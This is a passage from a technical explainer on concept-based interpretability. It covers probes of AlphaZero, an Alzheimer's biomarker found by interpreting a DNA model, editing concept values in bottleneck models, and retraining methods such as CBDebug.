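The fit mostly recovered what chess players already knew, partly because a regression on Stockfish's concepts can only give weights to those concepts. The errors of such a fit can point to something outside them. In a separate test, McGrath and colleagues used a probe to predict Stockfish's overall score from AlphaZero's activations, and looked at the positions with the largest errors. In 12 of these, the probe's score was more favourable to White than Stockfish's, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore such a capture because its search follows exchanges to the end, whereas AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the captures that could follow.

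### Chess concepts that people lack

Later work suggests that human concepts may cover only part of what a strong chess network computes. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a network with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in deeper layers. The network may use these concepts early and then discard them, or it may store them in a form that is harder to read. McGrath and colleagues offered both explanations when they saw a similar drop for threats in AlphaZero.

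Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, which appeared in a journal in 2025, searched AlphaZero for concepts that people don't have. They looked for directions in its activations that distinguish the line of play AlphaZero prefers from weaker alternatives. They then applied two filters:

- Novelty: activations from AlphaZero's own games had to account for the direction better than activations from human games did.
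- Teachability: a weaker version of AlphaZero had to learn from example positions for the concept, and then choose the stronger version's moves more often in new positions of the same kind.

In the final test, four leading grandmasters first chose moves in positions that illustrated the concepts, then studied such positions along with AlphaZero's preferred play, and finally chose moves in new positions. All four did better in the last phase than in the first, though some improved much more than others.

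With four players and no comparison group, the study can't separate learning a concept from getting used to this type of puzzle. The scoring also counts AlphaZero's choice as correct, which is reasonable because AlphaZero is far stronger than any person, but the same assumption would be risky in medicine.

Schut and colleagues discovered concepts in AlphaZero without fitting a surrogate, that is, a function that predicts AlphaZero's output from the concepts. Grandmasters learned the concepts from examples rather than from a written rule. The method can therefore find concepts that humans have no words for, but it doesn't produce a short statement that someone else could check.

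### Fragment length and Alzheimer's disease

In January 2026, a simplified account of a medical network led to a finding that researchers could test on new patients. In *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, the AI interpretability company Goodfire examined Pleiades, a seven-billion-parameter network that Prima Mente trained on human DNA and its methylation, the chemical tags that help to regulate genes. Prima Mente had used samples from 81 people, about half of them with Alzheimer's, to add a classifier that detects the disease from DNA fragments in the blood.

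Goodfire first used probes and found that Pleiades encodes both the methylation and the length of each fragment. Goodfire then trained a sparse autoencoder and traced the classifier's output back to the resulting concepts to find out which of these properties the classifier relied on. Nine concepts accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. This was surprising because earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation. Researchers already used fragment length to detect cancer, but hadn't studied it systematically for Alzheimer's.

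Goodfire then built a simple model from fragment length alone. It computed seven measures of length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate features. It ran feature selection on each of 100 random resamples of the training data and kept the 11 features chosen in at least 90% of them. The final model was a logistic regression on these features.

The test used 25 people from a different group. The score in the table is the chance that a model ranks a random patient above a random person without the disease, so guessing gives 0.5.

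| Features | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length did better than guessing on people the model had never seen, which is the main result. Its advantage over methylation is much less certain because the intervals overlap widely. The combined model scored only 0.51 on Parkinson's disease, so it doesn't seem to detect brain disease in general.

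The test also provides little evidence about whether the simple model describes Pleiades, because Goodfire reports how well the regression identifies patients but not how often it agrees with the network's classifier. The network may have served only as a source of the hypothesis. That can be enough for a discovery, but the 11 features shouldn't count as an explanation of Pleiades.

The result also doesn't establish a biological cause. Goodfire notes that fragment length could reflect the disease or something else that differs between patients and controls. For example, the fragments might be shorter just because a clinic stored patients' blood for longer before processing it. Testing a second group of people helps rule this out only if that group doesn't have the same problem.

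### Testing concepts at other hospitals

*Glyph* (Holland, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applies such a check on a much larger scale. It uses sparse autoencoders to extract 4,285 features from three medical networks, which process abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results. It then tests whether each feature predicts any of 141 diagnoses one to four years later, rather than fitting a surrogate to the networks' outputs. After a strict correction for the number of tests, 4,463 associations between features and later diagnoses remained, involving 397 features.

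Holland and colleagues looked for the same associations in other patients, without retraining. They found 69.3% of them in new patients at the original site and 74.3% at a second site. At a third site, in another state, they could test only the associations based on scans and reports, and 54.7% of those replicated. One association that replicated in all three groups linked signs of liver cirrhosis in the radiology report to later liver cancer. An increase of one standard deviation in that feature multiplied the odds of cancer by 2.45 in the original analysis, and by between 1.64 and 2.55 in the other three groups.

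A real association may fail to reappear in a small sample. The second site had 17,224 patients, but the new group at the original site had only 3,667, so a weak effect could more easily go undetected in the smaller group. Associations that do reappear can still mislead if hospitals share the same habits. The outcomes are diagnosis codes, which doctors may enter late or not at all. Some features also detected tubes and drains, which may predict illness because sick patients have them, not because they cause it. Holland and colleagues adjusted for some of these influences, but could adjust only for what the hospitals had recorded.

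Chess largely avoids this problem because its rules define the game completely, so a win in AlphaZero's training data is also a win in the real world.

### Equally good models with different rules

Even if the data are sound, different networks can fit them equally well. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting values and compared how the four versions replied to the Ruy Lopez, a common opening. Two versions gave the defence 3…Nf6 a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave 3…a6 a probability of 86–89%. Chess theorists consider the two defences about equally good. Someone who studied only one version might conclude that its most probable reply was the better move.

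*Finding Multiple Interpretations in Datasets* (Chak, 2026) argues that if a gene matters a lot to a model that predicts cancer, a biologist can conclude that the gene is critical only if no similarly accurate model does without it. Chak therefore proposes searching for models that perform equally well but rely on different features.

Barbiero and colleagues show how common this can be. They trained their networks on five splits of each dataset and measured how consistently the same concepts appeared in the resulting rules.

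| Task | Network accuracy | Rule matches network | Consistency of concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even digit | 99.8% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Bird species (CUB) | 93.0% | 99.9% | 35.5% |
| Whether a country is an electoral democracy | 94.5% | 90.9% | 46.3% |
| Survival in intensive care | 79.1% | 79.1% | 28.8% |

On CUB, the rules matched their networks almost perfectly, but the concepts in them varied widely between splits. This is probably partly because all photographs of a species have the same cleaned labels, so many different short lists of concepts can identify it. Each split also produced a new network, so some of the variation may come from differences between the networks.

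Surrogates of a single network can disagree too, especially when concepts vary together. Suppose a chess network's score is exactly 2 × material + 2 × mobility, with both concepts scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.95 because the side with more pieces usually has more moves. Moving a weight of δ from mobility to material changes the score by δ × (material − mobility), which has a variance of only 2δ²(1 − 0.95), or 0.1δ², compared with 15.6 for the network's score.

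| Weight of material | Weight of mobility | Variance reproduced | Score if material is 1 and mobility is −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 100% | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 99.4% | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 97.4% | 4 |

The last surrogate ignores mobility, which the network weights as heavily as material, yet still reproduces 97.4% of the variance. A penalty that favours few concepts could easily select this surrogate. Refitting on resampled data, as Goodfire did, can reveal unstable weights, but every refit may select the same wrong concept.

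A better test is to run the network on positions like the one in the last column, where a player has extra pieces that can hardly move. The three surrogates agree on most positions but score this one very differently, so the network's output shows which surrogate is closest to it. Concepts can't always be separated like this, because the rules of chess tie some of them together. As McGrath and colleagues point out, if a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen away also puts the king in check.

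## Correcting a prediction by editing concept values

Suppose a network classifies a chest x-ray as normal, but a radiologist sees fluid in the lungs that the probe for "fluid" did not detect. The radiologist can correct this concept value in two places, and the choice determines which model's prediction changes.

A surrogate edit replaces a concept's value in the list given to the surrogate q, then reruns q. In the earlier woodpecker example, the probe gave "red head" a value of 0.2. Setting it to 1 raises the surrogate's score from 1.3 to 3.7, but the network's own score for the photograph stays at 2.4. An activation edit instead changes the numbers at one of the network's layers until the probe there gives the corrected value, then runs the remaining layers on the changed numbers to get the network's own answer. This edit applies only to the current input. The network's weights stay the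 same, so it can make the same mistake on the next input.

Surrogate edits are quick and easy to follow, but they predict the network's response only if the surrogate responds to concepts as the network does. S-Learner's predictions, for example, were far off on restaurant reviews.

### Finding the nearest activations

Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, developed activation edits for networks that nobody had designed around concepts. They split the network at one layer, so that h turns the input x into activations z and g turns z into the output. The method has three steps:

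1. Fit a probe that predicts the concepts from z, using a small set of examples with concept labels.
2. For the input to be corrected, list the concept values c′ that the activations should express. Then search for activations z′ that stay close to z but from which the probe predicts c′.
3. Run the rest of the network on z′. The corrected output is g(z′).

The list c′ contains a value for every concept. Concepts the user hasn't corrected keep the values the probe predicted, so the search tries to keep those values unchanged.

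When editing concept values, the user supplies the concepts and the network produces the answer. The conceptual counterfactuals of Abid and colleagues work in the opposite direction, starting from the correct answer and searching for the concepts that would produce it.

For a single concept and a linear probe, step 2 has an exact solution. Let w be the probe's weights and s = w · z its current score (any constant can be moved into the target). The user wants the score to be t. Write δ for the shift from z to z′, which has to satisfy

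w · δ = t − s.

Any shift has a part along w and a part at right angles to it. The part at right angles doesn't affect the score and only makes the shift longer, so the shortest shift has the form δ = kw. Substituting this gives k|w|² = t − s, and therefore

z′ = z + w × (t − s) / |w|².

For example, let w = (3, 4) and z = (1, −1). The current score is 3 − 4 = −1. To reach a target of 4, the score has to rise by 5, and |w|² is 25, so k = 5/25 = 0.2. The shift kw is (0.6, 0.8), so the new activations are (1.6, −0.2) and the probe's score is 4.8 − 0.8 = 4. If the rest of the network computes 2a + b from the two activations, its output rises from 1 to 3.

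The edit changes an output with weights v by (t − s)(v · w)/|w|², which is 5 × 10/25 = 2 here. If v is at right angles to w, the output doesn't change. This is true of the woodpecker score 4a − 3b from the earlier example of a concept that a probe can read but the network doesn't use, so the same edit leaves that score at 7. A correct edit through an accurate probe can therefore have no effect on the answer.

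Most concepts need a slightly different calculation. A yes-or-no probe converts its score into a probability, which approaches 1 but never reaches it, so no activations match "yes" exactly. Laguna and colleagues therefore minimise

λ × (mismatch between the probe's prediction from z′ and c′) + (distance between z and z′).

A larger λ brings the probe's values closer to c′ but changes the activations more. If both terms are squared differences, an edit through one linear probe closes a fraction λ|w|²/(1 + λ|w|²) of the gap between the probe's original value and its target. With λ = 0.8, the value used in most of the paper's experiments, the score in the example would reach 3.76 instead of 4.

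In tests by Laguna and colleagues, larger values of λ made edits more effective, but on artificial data, many edited activations already lay outside the usual range at λ = 0.4. The later layers then have to process activations unlike any from real inputs, a problem that also affects deletion tests. When they measured the distance between activations only by direction, untuned networks responded less to edits, and the edits slightly reduced accuracy on animal photographs.

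An engineer can also edit concepts discovered by matrix factorisation by changing a concept's coefficient and rebuilding the activations, as in CRAFT's deletion test. Rebuilding loses some information, so *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) also tests edits that move the original activations along the concept's direction.

### Intervenability and fine-tuning

Laguna and colleagues call the average benefit of edits intervenability. If L measures the error of a prediction against the correct answer y, intervenability is

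average of [L(f(x), y) − L(g(z′), y)].

The average covers many inputs and many choices of which concepts to correct, such as a random half. Suppose the loss L is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct answer. If an edit raises this probability from 0.5 to 0.8, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.22, so the edit counts as 0.47 in the average. A negative average means that correcting concepts tends to make the answers worse.

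Low intervenability isn't necessarily a fault. As Laguna and colleagues point out, a network shouldn't respond to concepts that are irrelevant to the answer. Supplying the true concept values also does little for a network that already represents every concept correctly.

When edits should improve predictions but don't, Laguna and colleagues fine-tune the network. They repeatedly set a random half of the concepts to their true values, compute the edited activations, and adjust the weights of g to reduce the prediction error. The earlier layers h and the probe stay fixed, so each input's activations before an edit don't change. A more general version of the loss also includes the error without edits, but their experiments used only the error after edits.

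Fine-tuning trains the later layers to use the direction in which edits move the activations, so a tuned network that responds well to edits of "fluid in the lungs" is not evidence that the original network used that concept. An engineer who wants to know how the original network works should measure its response to edits before any tuning.

### Artificial data, animals and x-rays

Laguna and colleagues compared untuned and tuned networks with a concept bottleneck model and a post-hoc concept bottleneck model. The table shows how correcting concepts affected each model.

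| Data | Untuned network | Tuned network | Bottleneck model | Post-hoc bottleneck model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, complete concepts | Some benefit | Large benefit | Large benefit | Slightly less than tuned |
| Artificial, incomplete concepts | Some benefit | Larger benefit | Less accurate than untuned | Harm |
| Animals | Some benefit | Largest benefit | Large benefit | Large benefit |
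| Chest x-rays | No benefit | Largest benefit | Less than tuned | Slight benefit, none or harm |

The artificial data had 50,000 examples with 30 labelled concepts. These concepts fully determined a yes-or-no answer in the complete version, but in the incomplete version the answer also depended on 90 unlabelled concepts. The bottleneck model could not use the unlabelled concepts directly, while an ordinary network could, and it kept this advantage after fine-tuning.

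The animal photographs came from Animals with Attributes 2, which has 37,322 pictures of 50 species, labelled with 85 concepts. In one example, a network classified a grizzly bear as an otter, and editing a few concepts, including "fierce" and "timid", corrected the prediction. Laguna and colleagues also changed a correct "grizzly bear" prediction to "polar bear" by entering false concept values. As with the cleaned labels on CUB, all pictures of a species have the same concept labels, so the large benefits on this dataset are weak evidence that edits would help with harder tasks.

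The x-rays are a more realistic test. The dataset has 54,276 of them, one per patient, and the network had to predict whether the radiologist's report contained any finding. The 13 concepts were mostly specific findings, such as pneumonia or a fracture. Correcting them didn't help the untuned network, even though a person who knew their correct values could usually work out the answer. Laguna and colleagues suggest that the network relied little on these concepts.

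The probe was also much less accurate on the x-rays than on the animals. The chance that it ranked an x-ray with a concept above one without it averaged 0.74, compared with 0.99 for the animal concepts. But fine-tuning made edits effective without changing the activations, so the weak probe can't be the whole explanation. Before any edits, the tuned network separated x-rays with and without findings slightly better than the untuned one (0.808 against 0.789 on the same measure) and better than the bottleneck model (0.765). Results were similar on a second collection of x-rays from another hospital.

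Editing concept values worked poorly in post-hoc bottleneck models on the x-rays and the incomplete artificial data, and Laguna and colleagues suspect leakage is the cause. Adding a residual raised accuracy slightly but didn't make edits more effective.

On CUB, fine-tuning made edits more effective, but the tuned network was visibly less accurate than the original when no edits were made. Laguna and colleagues think accuracy fell because the concepts matched the network's activations poorly.

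The method needs few concept labels. On the complete artificial data, Laguna and colleagues normally used 10,000 labelled examples to fit the probe and tune the network, but edits still had a clear effect when they used only 50. Having so few labels harmed bottleneck models and post-hoc bottleneck models much more. Real images may require more than 50, because the artificial concepts were all about equally easy to predict. Labels from CLIP also worked in place of human ones on everyday photographs, where edits improved the untuned network's predictions and fine-tuning increased the benefit.

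### Which concept to correct first

Each correction takes a person's time, and a vocabulary can have over a hundred concepts. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) compared several rules for choosing which concepts to correct first. The simplest informed rule starts with the most uncertain concept, whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5.

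Correcting the most uncertain concepts first halved a bottleneck model's error on CUB after 12 corrections, compared with 43 in random order. After 20 corrections, the error had fallen by more than 16 percentage points in order of uncertainty and by less than 4 in random order.

The advantage of ordering corrections by uncertainty rather than at random was smaller when people corrected related concepts together, as they might when noting all the colours of a wing. CUB's concepts form 28 such groups. Halving the error took 11 groups in random order and 7 in order of uncertainty. When a fixed number of corrections was shared across many photographs, giving more to the difficult ones worked better than giving each the same number.

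Uncertainty doesn't measure how much a concept affects the answer. Another rule therefore chooses the concept whose correction should change the answer most, using the same kind of score as CB-SLICE. This rule worked best on SkinCon, a set of skin images with expert concept labels, although its advantage over random order was smaller than the gains on CUB. With k concepts, it requires running q about 2k + 2 times, or 226 times for CUB. Because q is small, this still costs much less than a doctor's time.

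Like CB-SLICE, both rules can miss mistakes made with high confidence. Shin and colleagues also tried correcting the concepts with the largest actual errors first, which worked very well on every dataset. Choosing concepts this way requires knowing their true values in advance, so the result only shows how much better a practical rule could be.

Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, combine the size of the expected correction with its effect on the answer:

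gain = |slope of the output with respect to the concept| × |expected value − current value|.

For a weighted sum, the slope is the weight. Suppose a photograph of a red-headed woodpecker has the concept values below, and the surrogate uses the same weights as before. The expected values for this species are 1 for the first two concepts and 0 for webbed feet.

| Concept | Value | Weight | Distance from 0.5 | Gain |
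|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red head | 0.9 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Chisel bill | 0.3 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Webbed feet | 0.5 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Ordering concepts by weight puts the red head first, although its value is already nearly right. Ordering them by uncertainty puts the webbed feet first, although they have the smallest weight. The gain rule puts the bill first because correcting it would raise the woodpecker score most.

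On birds, skin lesions and everyday objects, ordering by gain took fewer edits than ordering by weight to correct a wrong answer. However, Zhang, Barry and Brandao used the correct class to calculate the expected values. This is reasonable for an engineer investigating known errors, but a doctor making a diagnosis doesn't know the correct class. The expected-change rule suits diagnosis better because it needs only the model's probabilities.

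The best order also depends on the data. Laguna and colleagues found that choosing uncertain concepts made edits more effective on their animal photographs. It made no difference on their artificial data, probably because the concepts there were about equally hard to predict and equally useful.

### Correct edits that make the answer worse

Entering true concept values usually improves overall accuracy, but it also makes some right answers wrong. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports an experiment that raised the value of every concept an image's labels marked as present. Accuracy on CUB rose from 76.5% to 83.2%. The edits corrected 60.7% of the wrong answers (about 830 photographs) but made 9.9% of the right ones wrong (about 440). On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, they corrected 41.1% of the wrong answers and made 2.7% of the right ones wrong.

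One cause is that q may never have been trained on true concept values. Shin and colleagues found that edits generally worked best when q had been trained on them. On SkinCon, edits increased the average error of models whose q had been trained on predicted values. A surrogate like CME can have the same problem.

If a model is trained on the cleaned CUB labels, a user who enters what the photograph shows could also make the prediction worse. Most black terns have black underparts, but some have white ones. Shin and colleagues found that such a model could need the value "black" to recognise even the terns with white underparts.

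Correcting only some of the concepts can also make a right prediction wrong, because errors can cancel out. Suppose a restaurant's score is the sum of a food value and a service value, and the food is bad (0) but the service is good (1). If the probes get both wrong, the surrogate computes 1 + 0 = 1, which is the right total. Correcting only the food gives 0 + 0 = 0, which is wrong. Correcting the service as well makes the total right again.

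Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, studied this problem in models that also have a residual. They define the harm of correcting a set of concepts S as

harm(S) = average loss after correcting S − average loss before.

They prove that even correcting every labelled concept can do harm. Their example can be adapted to birds. Suppose the correct score adds 1 for a red head and 3 for a tree trunk, but tree trunks are not labelled. The model stores one extra value, which is 1 if its prediction for "red head" differs from the true value of "tree trunk", and 0 if they match. It can then infer whether there is a trunk by comparing this value with its prediction for the head.

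A photograph shows both a red head and a trunk, so the right score is 4. The model misses the red head.

| | Red head | Extra value | Implied tree trunk | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | No | 1 | Yes | 3 |
| After the edit | Yes | 1 | No | 1 |

Correcting the head raises the error from 1 to 3. The extra value made sense only in combination with the wrong prediction, and the edit changed the prediction but left the extra value in place. The harm grows without limit as the trunk's weight increases. Verghese, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues show that this can happen even in a model that comes arbitrarily close to meeting Espinosa Zarlenga's two earlier conditions for benign leakage.

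For real photographs, Verghese and colleagues made 80 different sets of 50 CUB concepts and trained three models on each. The first had no special training for edits. The second also learned to give the right answer when all 50 concepts had their true values. The third had an additional penalty whenever correcting one more concept increased the loss:

average of max(0, loss after the next correction − loss before it).

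They then tested each model with the same 512 random orders of correction. In the models with no special training, correcting all 50 concepts increased the average loss by 0.0198. After training on fully corrected concepts, it reduced the average loss by 0.0019. But in 91.2% of the orders, the loss still rose above its uncorrected value at some point. The additional penalty reduced this share to 51.4% and the largest increase during partial correction from 0.0054 to 0.0004 on average. Accuracy without edits stayed at about 78% in all three cases.

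The 91.2% is less bad than it sounds because it counts any increase in the average loss, however small. But averaging over all test photographs can hide serious harm to a few of them. The corrections also used the noisy labels for individual photographs, so some corrections were probably wrong.

Verghese and colleagues found that partial edits did more harm when the labelled concepts left more of the answer unexplained. This held both on CUB and on artificial data, where they could test every possible order of edits. An engineer whose set of concepts is incomplete should therefore test partial edits on labelled examples before anyone relies on them.

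### Spreading a correction to related concepts

If a bird's breast is red, its underparts are probably red too. A person who corrects the model's value for breast color usually has to correct the value for underparts color separately, and until then the model uses an unlikely combination. Stochastic concept bottleneck models learn which concepts vary together, so correcting one also updates related ones.

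Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, add this ability to an existing bottleneck model without changing the rest of it. They treat the concept scores, before conversion to probabilities, as a multivariate normal distribution. The existing model supplies the means μ, and a small new module learns the covariance matrix Σ, which records how strongly the scores vary together. When a user sets the scores of the concepts in S to new values η, the means of the remaining concepts R become

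μ_R + Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ (η − μ_S).

Correcting one score changes each of the others by the size of the correction, multiplied by the covariance of the two scores and divided by the variance of the corrected score. Suppose a bird has a red breast and red underparts, but the scores for "red breast" and "red underparts" are −1 and −0.5, both of which mean "no". Each score has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8. Raising the breast score to 3 is a correction of 4, so the underparts score rises by 3.2 to 2.7, which means "yes".

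Hoffmann and colleagues tested the method on CUB. The table shows accuracy averaged over the sequence of corrections, from no concepts corrected to all 112.

| Model | Random order | Most uncertain first |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck model | 0.893 | 0.955 |
| With the covariance module | 0.908 | 0.968 |
| With the module, trained on edits | 0.885 | 0.971 |
| Stochastic model trained from scratch | 0.909 | 0.967 |

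The module helped whether concepts were corrected in random order or with the most uncertain first. But correcting uncertain concepts first helped the ordinary model about four times as much as adding the module did in random order. Training the module on edits gave the best result in one column and the worst in the other. The basic module took about 12 minutes to train, while a stochastic model trained from scratch took more than two hours. However, the model trained from scratch improved faster over the first few corrections, which matter most because people rarely make dozens.

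Hoffmann and colleagues point out that switching the module off restores the original predictions exactly, which could be useful if a regulator has already approved the model. They tested it only on CUB, where the cleaned labels make concepts unusually predictable from one another, so the benefit may be smaller on other datasets. *Graph Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) takes a similar approach, using a learned graph to pass each correction on to neighbouring concepts. This made edits more effective on both bird images and chest x-rays.

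Spreading corrections among the named concepts leaves a residual unchanged, which caused the harm in the tree-trunk example. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) includes the residual values in the same normal distribution, so a correction can change them too. If red heads and trunks occur independently, each in half of the photographs, the residual value and the predicted head are uncorrelated overall, so a single covariance for all photographs couldn't repair the tree-trunk example. Marcou and colleagues calculate a separate covariance for each photograph, which could in principle capture the connection.

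In a test on CUB with only 22 of the 112 concepts, the model classified 68.2% of the photographs correctly before any edits, compared with 49.0% for a stochastic model without a residual. Correcting all 22 concepts raised its accuracy above 90%. A simple classifier that received only the true values of these concepts reached 84.9%, so the corrected model was still using information from its residual.

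A large residual can make edits almost useless. When Marcou and colleagues increased it from 20 values to 500, correcting concepts hardly changed accuracy unless training had penalized wrong answers made after all concepts were corrected. With that penalty, edits worked about equally well at both sizes.

Spreading a correction can also introduce errors. When Marcou and colleagues corrected concept values on the animal photographs, the average accuracy of those values fell slightly after the first few corrections and recovered only as they made more.

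## Making a correction permanent

A radiologist who corrects the value for "fluid" on one x-ray will have to correct it again on the next one if the network makes the same mistake. There are three ways to make a correction last:

- deploy the surrogate instead of the network, after correcting its rule;
- set the weight of an unwanted concept to zero, in a model that predicts its answer from concepts;
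- retrain the network, using the correction to change the training data or the training method.

Deploying the surrogate gives users a different model, which has to be accurate enough on its own. The second remedy usually also requires replacing the original network, because an ordinary network has no weight for "tree trunk" that an engineer could set to zero. Only retraining can correct the original network. Laguna and colleagues also retrain a network when they fine-tune it, but they do so to make it respond to edits, not to remove a fault.

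### Pruning a concept from a class

Yuksekgonul and colleagues designed post-hoc concept bottleneck models partly to make corrections permanent. The classifier in such a model is a weighted sum of concept values, sometimes with a residual. For networks based on CLIP, they also defined concepts with words. They chose the words by looking up each class in ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts that lists whiskers and sharp claws for "cat".

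To prune a concept, the engineer sets its weight for one class to zero. Suppose every table in the training pictures has a dog next to it, and the classifier has learned

table score = 3(dog) + 1(fur) + 2(wood).

Pruning "dog" leaves 1(fur) + 2(wood). The scores for tables are now lower than before, while those for other classes haven't changed, so the model may overlook tables. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore also tried rescaling the remaining positive weights by

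1 + (sum of pruned weights) / (sum of remaining weights).

The factor here is 1 + 3/3 = 2, which gives 2(fur) + 4(wood).

The researchers tested both versions on ten cases from MetaShift, a collection of photographs of objects grouped by what else is in the picture. In one case, the model learned to recognise tables from pictures with dogs and then had to recognise them in pictures with cats. The researchers pruned the concept they knew to be spurious. For comparison, they fine-tuned the model on pictures from the new setting, though engineers often don't have such pictures.

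| Model | Unedited | Pruned | Pruned and rescaled | Fine-tuned on new setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without residual | 65.6% | 68.6% | 75.0% | 85.9% |
| With residual | 65.7% | 67.2% | 71.3% | 86.1% |

Without a residual, pruning and rescaling achieved almost half the gain from fine-tuning. Pruning alone reduced accuracy in three of the ten cases, but pruning with rescaling never did. But these figures appear to cover only the affected class. Rescaling makes the model predict "table" more often, which raises accuracy on pictures of tables even if the model also starts to mistake beds for tables.

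### A user study and its replication

An engineer usually doesn't know the spurious concept in advance. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore asked 30 volunteer machine-learning practitioners and researchers to edit models in nine such cases. In one, every keyboard in the training pictures appeared with a cat. Participants saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class and chose which to prune. They didn't see any accuracy figures until the end, but the instructions suggested removing concepts that seemed unrelated to the class.

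On average, participants pruned 3.65 concepts per case in 34 seconds. All 30 improved the average accuracy over the nine cases, and eight improved it in every case. The table compares their choices with pruning the same number of concepts at random, and with a "greedy" search that repeatedly prunes the concept whose removal most improves accuracy on the test pictures. The last row comes from a replication by Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues (2024), *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*.

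| Study | Unedited | Random | Users | Greedy | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, without residual | 62.0% | 60.4% | 71.9% | 74.0% | 82.4% |
| Original, with residual | 64.2% | 62.2% | 73.6% | 76.6% | 85.6% |
| Replication | 82.2% | 74.1% | 73.3% | 74.7% | – |

In the original study, random pruning slightly reduced accuracy, so the gain came from the participants' choices. Their choices reduced accuracy on the other classes only slightly. In the keyboard case, with a residual, pruning raised accuracy on keyboards from 52.0% to 78.8% and accuracy over all five classes from 76.4% to 81.1%. If accuracy on the other four classes had not fallen, overall accuracy would have risen by 5.4 points instead of 4.7.

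In the replication, users' edits had the opposite effect, reducing accuracy by almost nine points, slightly more than random pruning did. In a separate test, pruning the known spurious concept raised accuracy only from 86.37% to 86.39%. Midavaine and colleagues did confirm most of the other claims about post-hoc bottleneck models.

The replicators' unedited models were much more accurate than the original ones, so they may have relied less on the spurious concepts and had less to gain. Even the greedy search made them worse, which suggests that many of the pruned concepts were useful. The replicators also had to work around missing details and code, so their set-up may have differed from the original. Since the reason for the disagreement is unknown, an engineer shouldn't assume that removing an implausible concept will help, and should measure the edited model's accuracy on pictures without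 the suspected shortcut before deploying it.

### Retraining with CBDebug

Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, describe two reasons why removing a concept may not be enough. The remaining concepts may carry some of the same information, and a model that relied heavily on the removed concept may have learned too little about the others. Their method, CBDebug, therefore retrains the model after an expert has marked the unwanted concepts. It has four steps:

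1. **Label.** Run every training picture through the model and record its values for the marked concepts. The expert's judgement about a few concepts thus becomes a label for each picture, such as how much water it shows.
2. **Reweight.** Give more weight to pictures in which the unwanted concept and the class don't occur in their usual combination.
3. **Augment.** Add unwanted concepts to pictures with low weights, without changing their class labels. A waterbird on a lake might get a faint overlay of bamboo.
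4. **Retrain** on the new pictures with the new weights.

For the second step, CBDebug makes a copy of the data in which it shuffles the class labels, so that they no longer have any connection with the unwanted concepts. It then trains a classifier to distinguish real pairs of concept values and class labels from shuffled ones. If the classifier gives a pair a probability η of being shuffled, the picture's weight is

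u = η / (1 − η).

Suppose half the birds are waterbirds, and 90% of each kind are on their usual background. Waterbirds on land make up 5% of the real pairs but 25% of the shuffled ones. An ideal classifier gives them η = 25/30, so their weight is 5. Waterbirds on water make up 45% of the real pairs and 25% of the shuffled ones, so their weight is 25/45, or about 0.56. With these weights, all four combinations of bird and background count equally, and the background no longer helps predict the bird.

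Enouen and Galhotra tested CBDebug on post-hoc bottleneck models and on PIP-Net, a network whose concepts are typical image patches instead of words. Six computer science graduate students marked the unwanted concepts. The datasets were Waterbirds and a version of MetaShift with cats and dogs indoors and outdoors. The table gives worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of class and background where the model does worst. ProtoPDebug, an earlier method, trains a network not to respond to patches the user has marked, and it doesn't work with post-hoc models.

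| Method | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc, Waterbirds | Post-hoc, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Removal only | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Removal and ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| ProtoPDebug | 71.6% | 52.4% | – | – |
| Reweighting without augmentation | 74.2% | 56.1% | 55.6% | 87.3% |
| CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

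CBDebug improved on the original model in all four settings. Removal alone helped PIP-Net slightly but harmed the post-hoc models, which Enouen and Galhotra attribute to those models having fewer concepts (roughly 10–30, compared with 100–200 for PIP-Net). The largest gain, from 25.8% to 51.9%, left the model barely better than the 50% expected from guessing between two classes. It also varied widely between sessions, with a standard deviation of 16 points.

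The students agreed much more often about which patches were spurious than about which words were spurious. Average agreement between pairs of students who judged the same model was 97.9% and 82.4% for PIP-Net on the two datasets, but only 51.4% and 44.8% for the post-hoc models.

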